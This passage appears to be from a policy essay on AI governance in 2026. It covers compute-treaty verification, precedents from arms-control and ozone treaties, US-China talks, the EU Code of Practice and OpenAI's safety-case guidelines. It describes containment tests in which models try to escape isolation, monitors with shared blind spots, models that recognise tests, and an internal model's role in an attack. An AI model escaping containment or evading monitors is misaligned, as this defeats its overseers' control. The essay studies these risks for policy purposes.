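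Some parts of verification have passed early tests. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud checked the training records of small language models and caught all the attacks then known. Prime Intellect has used a method called TOPLOC to check the answers that strangers' computers contributed to the training of INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. But a state can spend far more on cheating than the opponents in either test, and it may control the building where the chips are. A joint trial by the United States and China at one ordinary data centre would be much better evidence.

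Verification would also confirm only that a state had followed the technical rule, and a model below a compute limit can still be dangerous.

### Nuclear, biological and ozone agreements

People who draft AI treaties often borrow from older ones. For example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) uses principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. How useful the older agreements are as models depends on whether others can detect the forbidden activity, whether states have a substitute for it, and how much a state gains by cheating.

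| Subject | Visibility | Substitute | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fairly high: special materials and large plants | Alliances; civilian nuclear power | Large, but others can still deter the cheat |
| Biological weapons | Low: the same laboratories make vaccines | Other weapons | Uncertain |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | High: scientists can measure them in the air | Other chemicals at moderate cost | Small savings |
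| Frontier AI | High for the largest runs, low for small ones | Narrow or less capable AI | Disputed, possibly enormous |

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone had the easiest task. Every member of the United Nations has joined, partly because members of the protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. When factories in eastern China began producing one of these chemicals illegally after 2012, scientists detected the rise in the atmosphere. They published their findings in 2018, and production soon fell again. No comparable method can detect an AI training run from a distance, and waiting several years for a warning about AI would be far too long.

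The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added them, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose trade secrets without catching cheats. Companies would make the same objection to inspections of AI data centres, so inspection methods that protect secrets are important politically as well as technically.

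The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is closest to what an AI agreement would need. It has 191 members, and its inspectors measure nuclear materials at declared sites. They missed Iraq's secret programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and many states have since accepted broader inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without ever joining, and North Korea joined, withdrew and built them too. The world has so far survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think it would not survive even one superintelligence. The agreement they propose would therefore have to work better than the nuclear treaty.

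A state that cheated on an AI agreement could also move faster than one enriching uranium for a bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A state that seized a monitored site with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. Other states would have to decide on a response within that month, or keep chips in smaller groups so that a state would gain less by seizing one site.

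A government's incentive to cheat on an agreement depends on whether it believes a superintelligence can be controlled. A government that expects to control one may see a chance of permanent dominance, while one convinced that nobody can has nothing to gain from building it secretly. Researchers who persuade governments that the danger is real therefore make an agreement more likely and cheating less attractive.

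### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington summit that followed ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but both governments announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

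The channel could help if one country's AI agents accidentally attacked the other's computers and the victim mistook this for an act of war. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A 1971 US-Soviet agreement went further by obliging each side to notify the other immediately of any accident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon.

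On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

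TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. For now, either president could drop this shared position without breaking an agreement. The next dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but neither government appears to have published a result by early December. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

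A binding treaty looks unlikely while Trump is in office. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation, but much of what he offers is open-source AI and help for developing countries, which would spread the technology rather than limit it. Gulf News reports that China has also proposed export controls on its AI tools that are capable of hacking. These controls would be national rather than international, but they could reduce one of the dangers the US government complains about.

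In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both inform governments about non-military AI but cannot bind them. The panel summarises research and may not prescribe policy. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against their appointment. The panel could eventually supply the expert finding that Wilson's treaty requires, though no state has agreed to act on such a finding.

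The summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023 have produced declarations and company commitments. China and the United States both signed the first declaration, which recognised the risk of catastrophic harm. At Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans, and several laws now require similar ones. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration of 2025. More than 80 countries endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which focused more on access and economic development than on catastrophic risk.

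The clearest legal obligations are in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It requires states that ratify it to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States outside Europe can join. The convention exempts national security and lets each state choose how to apply its principles to private companies. It does not limit AI training or provide for international inspections.

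## Dividing the work between regulation, containment and safe design

Conventions and national laws can only govern what people do about a model. Engineers still have to isolate the model or train it to behave well, and a regulator has to know which of these precautions are worth requiring. The table compares regulation, containment and safe design on six questions.

| Question | Regulation | Containment | Safe design |
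|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Legislators, officials and courts, then developers | Whoever trains, tests or runs the system | The developer, before and during training |
| What does it do about a non-participant? | Cuts off its customers and chips, if officials can find it | Nothing, unless potential victims protect their own systems | Nothing, unless the safe method is also the cheapest |
| Does it weaken as AI grows more able? | Yes, if rules and officials fall behind | Usually | Uncertain, but the evidence becomes harder to check |
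| How can anyone tell that it works? | Inspections and incident records | Repeated attempts to break out | Tests, study of the model's workings, proofs for narrow systems |
| What does it cost? | Delay, administration, concentrated power | Extra computing, slower research, a less useful product | Research, and perhaps weaker performance |
| How does it fail? | Too slowly, or by accepting paperwork | Suddenly, through one overlooked gap | Unnoticed, until the system meets an unfamiliar situation |

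A developer who refuses to cooperate can ignore other people's containment methods and safe designs. But potential victims can also limit what an AI system can reach. A hospital that keeps its patient records off the internet has partly contained every outside AI agent, including those whose owners break the law. And if a safe design cost less than the alternatives and worked as well, even reckless developers would have a reason to use it.

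Nobody has built a frontier model using safe design, so it is uncertain whether the approach becomes less effective as systems become more capable. A system that truly deferred to people might keep doing so as its abilities grew. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. OpenAI has also found that more capable models are harder to monitor, which makes it harder to know whether any design has worked.

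Containment is easier to test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents that engineers have isolated them from. If an attempt succeeds, engineers learn of a gap they can close. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, they can be 95% confident that the escape rate is below one in 1,000, by the rule given earlier for rare failures. That result holds only for attackers as capable as the ones in the test, so engineers have to repeat the tests for each stronger model.

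Containment's costs are also easier to estimate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Tighter security also significantly delayed frontier research. It can delay safety research too, which is presumably why OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first.

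### What the rules already ask of engineers

The three responses are seldom alternatives, because a law can require containment or evidence of safe design. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice as the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Its main provisions draw on both technical fields:

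| Part of the Code | What a developer that signs must do | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 4.2 | Develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable | Both |
| Measure 5.1 | Adopt safeguards that can withstand attack, such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse requests, or limiting access to vetted users | Both |
| Measures 6.1 and 6.2 | Specify which attackers it intends to keep out, including insiders, and protect the model against them | Containment |
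| Measure 7.2 | Justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and describe what would invalidate the justification | Evidence from both |

Measure 7.2 comes close to requiring a safety case. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed an ability or somebody gets around a safeguard. However, the developer still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not need officials' approval before it sells the model. If it is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version, it can send the full report up to 15 working days after the model goes on sale.

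The Code exempts a model from the security measures if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The measures also end when the developer publishes the weights. Both rules are reasonable, because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download it or a more capable one. But if open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, the duty to protect a new model may lapse within months of its release. If the developer intends to publish the weights, safety depends almost entirely on the risk assessment made beforehand.

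US state laws leave more of the detail to the developer's own plan. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies one set of procedures to both California's law and the EU's. It covers the models OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only where they might get around human oversight. This limit is significant because an internal model played a part in the attack on Hugging Face.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a check at an earlier stage. It argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would amount to full safety cases. They would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, so good results in only one of these would not satisfy the guidelines.

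According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also have another member of the team write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the people running the training have to answer it. The senior reviewers, who include the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model. By November, OpenAI was also requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. These are still commitments by a company that employs all the reviewers with a veto and can rewrite its guidelines whenever it likes. A legislature could address both problems by requiring that the safety case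 and the dissenting report go to a regulator with the power to stop the run.

### When nobody knows how to comply

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds significant limitations in current alignment safety cases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's list but doubts that completing all of it would produce an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

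If a law required a full safety case and officials interpreted the requirement strictly, no developer could meet it, and the law would become a ban that the legislature might not have intended. Similarly, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to make OpenAI halt the development of ChatGPT until it has guardrails that a third party has approved, thezvi reports. Such a halt has no clear end unless somebody can define adequate guardrails.

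A loose interpretation might be worse, because developers would submit long documents that proved little and the public would be falsely reassured when the regulator accepted them. The legislature could also delay the duty until the method was ready, as the EU did with its rules on high-risk systems.

A law can sometimes lead an industry to develop a method it lacks. In 1970, the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by about 90% within five or six years, although they had no proven way to do it. The carmakers won several extensions, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, and the industry met the original targets for two of the three pollutants by the early 1980s. Officials could measure exhaust emissions, but there is no comparable instrument for alignment, so a regulator might be unable to distinguish a developer that had solved the problem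 from one that only argued convincingly that it had.

The EU's Code generally asks for the state of the art, which rises as methods improve, so it avoids demanding the impossible. It mentions techniques that barely exist for frontier models, such as quantitative guarantees about behaviour, but only as examples. However, the best available practice may still be poor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety plans of 12 developers. A company that adopted the best practices from all 12 would score only 54%, though that is three times the current median. These grades are for the plans, and a company's conduct may be better or worse.

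A more workable law would require what engineers can already do, such as isolating risky tests and keeping logs that nobody can alter. It would also make developers list what they cannot yet show about a model, and restrict the model accordingly. The law might let a developer with weak evidence of alignment train a model offline but not connect it to the internet. OpenAI says it already takes a similar approach, relying more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access.

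The regulator would also need someone to update the list of feasible methods. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. That body could probably update the list faster than a legislature, but its founders would be writing the standards by which officials would judge them.

### How much several safeguards are worth

Since any one safeguard may fail, developers use several at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company relies on an isolated network, a monitoring system and alignment training, and that each fails in 10% of dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

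0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a shared cause defeats all three safeguards in 5% of dangerous situations, while each still fails 10% of the time overall. In the other 95% of situations, each safeguard fails with some probability q, so

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10,

which makes q about 0.053. The chance that all three fail is then

0.05 + 0.95q³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

That is 50 times the first result. An auditor who tested each safeguard separately would find the same 10% failure rate in both cases and might miss the difference. The next table shows what the company would gain from various improvements.

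| Arrangement | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards | 0.1% |
| Three safeguards with the shared cause | 5.0% |
| The same, plus a fourth that the shared cause also defeats | 5.0% |
| Three safeguards, with the shared cause half as common | 2.5% |
| Three safeguards with the shared cause, plus a fourth that fails independently 10% of the time | 0.5% |

Adding more safeguards that fail from the same cause is almost useless. The company does much better by making that cause rarer, or by adding a safeguard that the cause does not affect.

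Commercial pressure can weaken several safeguards at once. A company in a hurry to release a model may shorten its tests, give agents internet access too early and dismiss alerts as false alarms. Reliance on the developer's own tests can do the same. If those tests underestimate what a model can do, engineers may build a weak network barrier, tune the monitor to look for the wrong behaviour and accept too little evidence of alignment. A model that recognises when it is being tested could cause the same underestimate.

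Using AI models as guards may add a further weakness, because a guard trained similarly to the model it monitors may have the same blind spots. OpenAI already uses automated investigators to examine suspicious activity, and it expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

Regulation does not physically stop an agent, but it can reduce the shared causes of failure. A rule that binds every competitor relieves some of the pressure to hurry, and a regulator that commissions its own tests doesn't inherit the developer's mistakes. But a badly written rule could create a shared cause of failure. If the law made every company use the same approved monitoring system, one method of evading that system would work everywhere.

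### Few or many developers, slow or fast progress

How much to rely on regulation, containment and safe design depends on how many developers could build a dangerous system and how quickly AI improves compared with the time officials need to react. Progress counts as slow here if a law still suits the best models when it takes effect.

If there are few developers and progress is slow, society can rely mainly on regulation. Officials can know every company, station inspectors at each one, and learn from one generation of models before the next arrives. Containment would usually hold long enough for engineers to fix its gaps, and developers would have time to improve their safety cases. Experts would disagree mainly about how strict the rules should be. Some would argue that slow progress gives companies time to correct their own mistakes, and that heavy rules would protect the incumbents.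 Others would see this period as the best chance to establish a strong regulator before the industry became too powerful to control.

If there are few developers but progress is fast, containment has to be the main safeguard at first, because engineers can tighten it without waiting for a new law. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and then gives staff another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false or pause the activity. Once someone orders a stop, its system can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds, according to ITHome. This process may still be too slow. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the "flash crash" of 2010, to which automated trading contributed, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour.

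Regulation can still help in a fast race if legislators act beforehand. A regulator that already has inspectors on site and the power to order a pause can use both within hours, and if there are few developers, it has to reach only those companies. The main dispute is over how to use the time that containment provides. Scher and colleagues would stop further development because they expect containment to fail against a superintelligence. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and would slow development instead. The answer depends largely on whether developers can safely use contained AI systems to help design safer successors.

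When there are many developers but progress is slow, safe design becomes more important. Inspectors cannot visit everyone, and careless developers will not contain their systems properly. A safe method that costs little can spread through free software and published research to people no regulator has heard of. But it has to be part of what makes the model work, because users can remove a separate safeguard from an open-weight model. Until such a method exists, the public has to rely on potential victims' defences, which slow progress leaves time to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is strongest in this situation. Someone who believes that a single small developer could cause a catastrophe would reply that good average behaviour is not enough, and would want much closer surveillance.

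The combination of many developers and fast progress is the worst case, because nobody has time to write new rules and each new ability spreads before defenders are ready. Safety would again depend mostly on safe design, but only on designs that developers had already finished and adopted. Regulation would contribute most by preventing or delaying this situation, through rules on chip sales, the theft of models and the publication of weights. Hendrycks and his co-authors would add the threat of sabotage between states. Scher and colleagues would want an international halt well before this point. Other experts consider the scenario unlikely, because experiments and chip factories take time however capable the software becomes.

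The situation can also change quickly. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that even if the first AGI were expensive to develop, copying it could be cheap. They also describe a conceptual breakthrough that would let AGI run on far less hardware. This would speed up progress and increase the number of capable developers at the same time, so a government could not count on one change as a warning of the other.

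In 2026 the world looks closest to having few developers and fast progress, though the number of developers is rising. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about five to 15 companies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026, leading Chinese systems were three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models, and frontier development in China had spread from one laboratory to several. These conditions favour strict containment now, legal powers that officials can use at short notice, and heavy spending on safe design before more developers catch up.

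### Acting now or waiting to learn more

People who want to delay regulation stress one side of the evidence dilemma, the risk that early rules will entrench the wrong precautions. If legislators waited, they could learn from incidents and base the law on methods that work.

The opposing argument is that the chance to act may disappear. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change while its harms are still hard to foresee, but by the time the harms are clear, so many people depend on it that it is hard to change. By then the companies may also be richer and better at lobbying. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory national rules and "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. His proposals need close examination because a company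 that supports an early law has a better chance of shaping it, but this does not refute the argument for acting.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose the risk is the same in each of the next ten years, and that a law passed now would remove 30% of it, while a better law passed in two years would remove 60%. If nobody ever improved the early law, it would remove the equivalent of 10 × 0.3 = 3 years of risk. The later law would remove 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 years, so waiting looks better. But if the later law has only a 50% chance of passing, waiting would remove only 2.4 years of risk on average.

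Passing the early law and replacing it with the better one after two years would remove the most risk, 5.4 years' worth (2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.6). The choice depends largely on whether an early law makes a better one easier or harder to pass. An early law may help by giving officials experience and information, or hurt if politicians conclude that they have dealt with the problem. The calculation also assumes that the risk does not grow. If most of the danger lies several years away, the quality of the later law matters more and the first two years matter less.

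Legislators can make revision more likely by scheduling it. The drafters of the EU Code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates that could take effect immediately in exceptional cases. On a two-year schedule, the first review would be due in July 2027.
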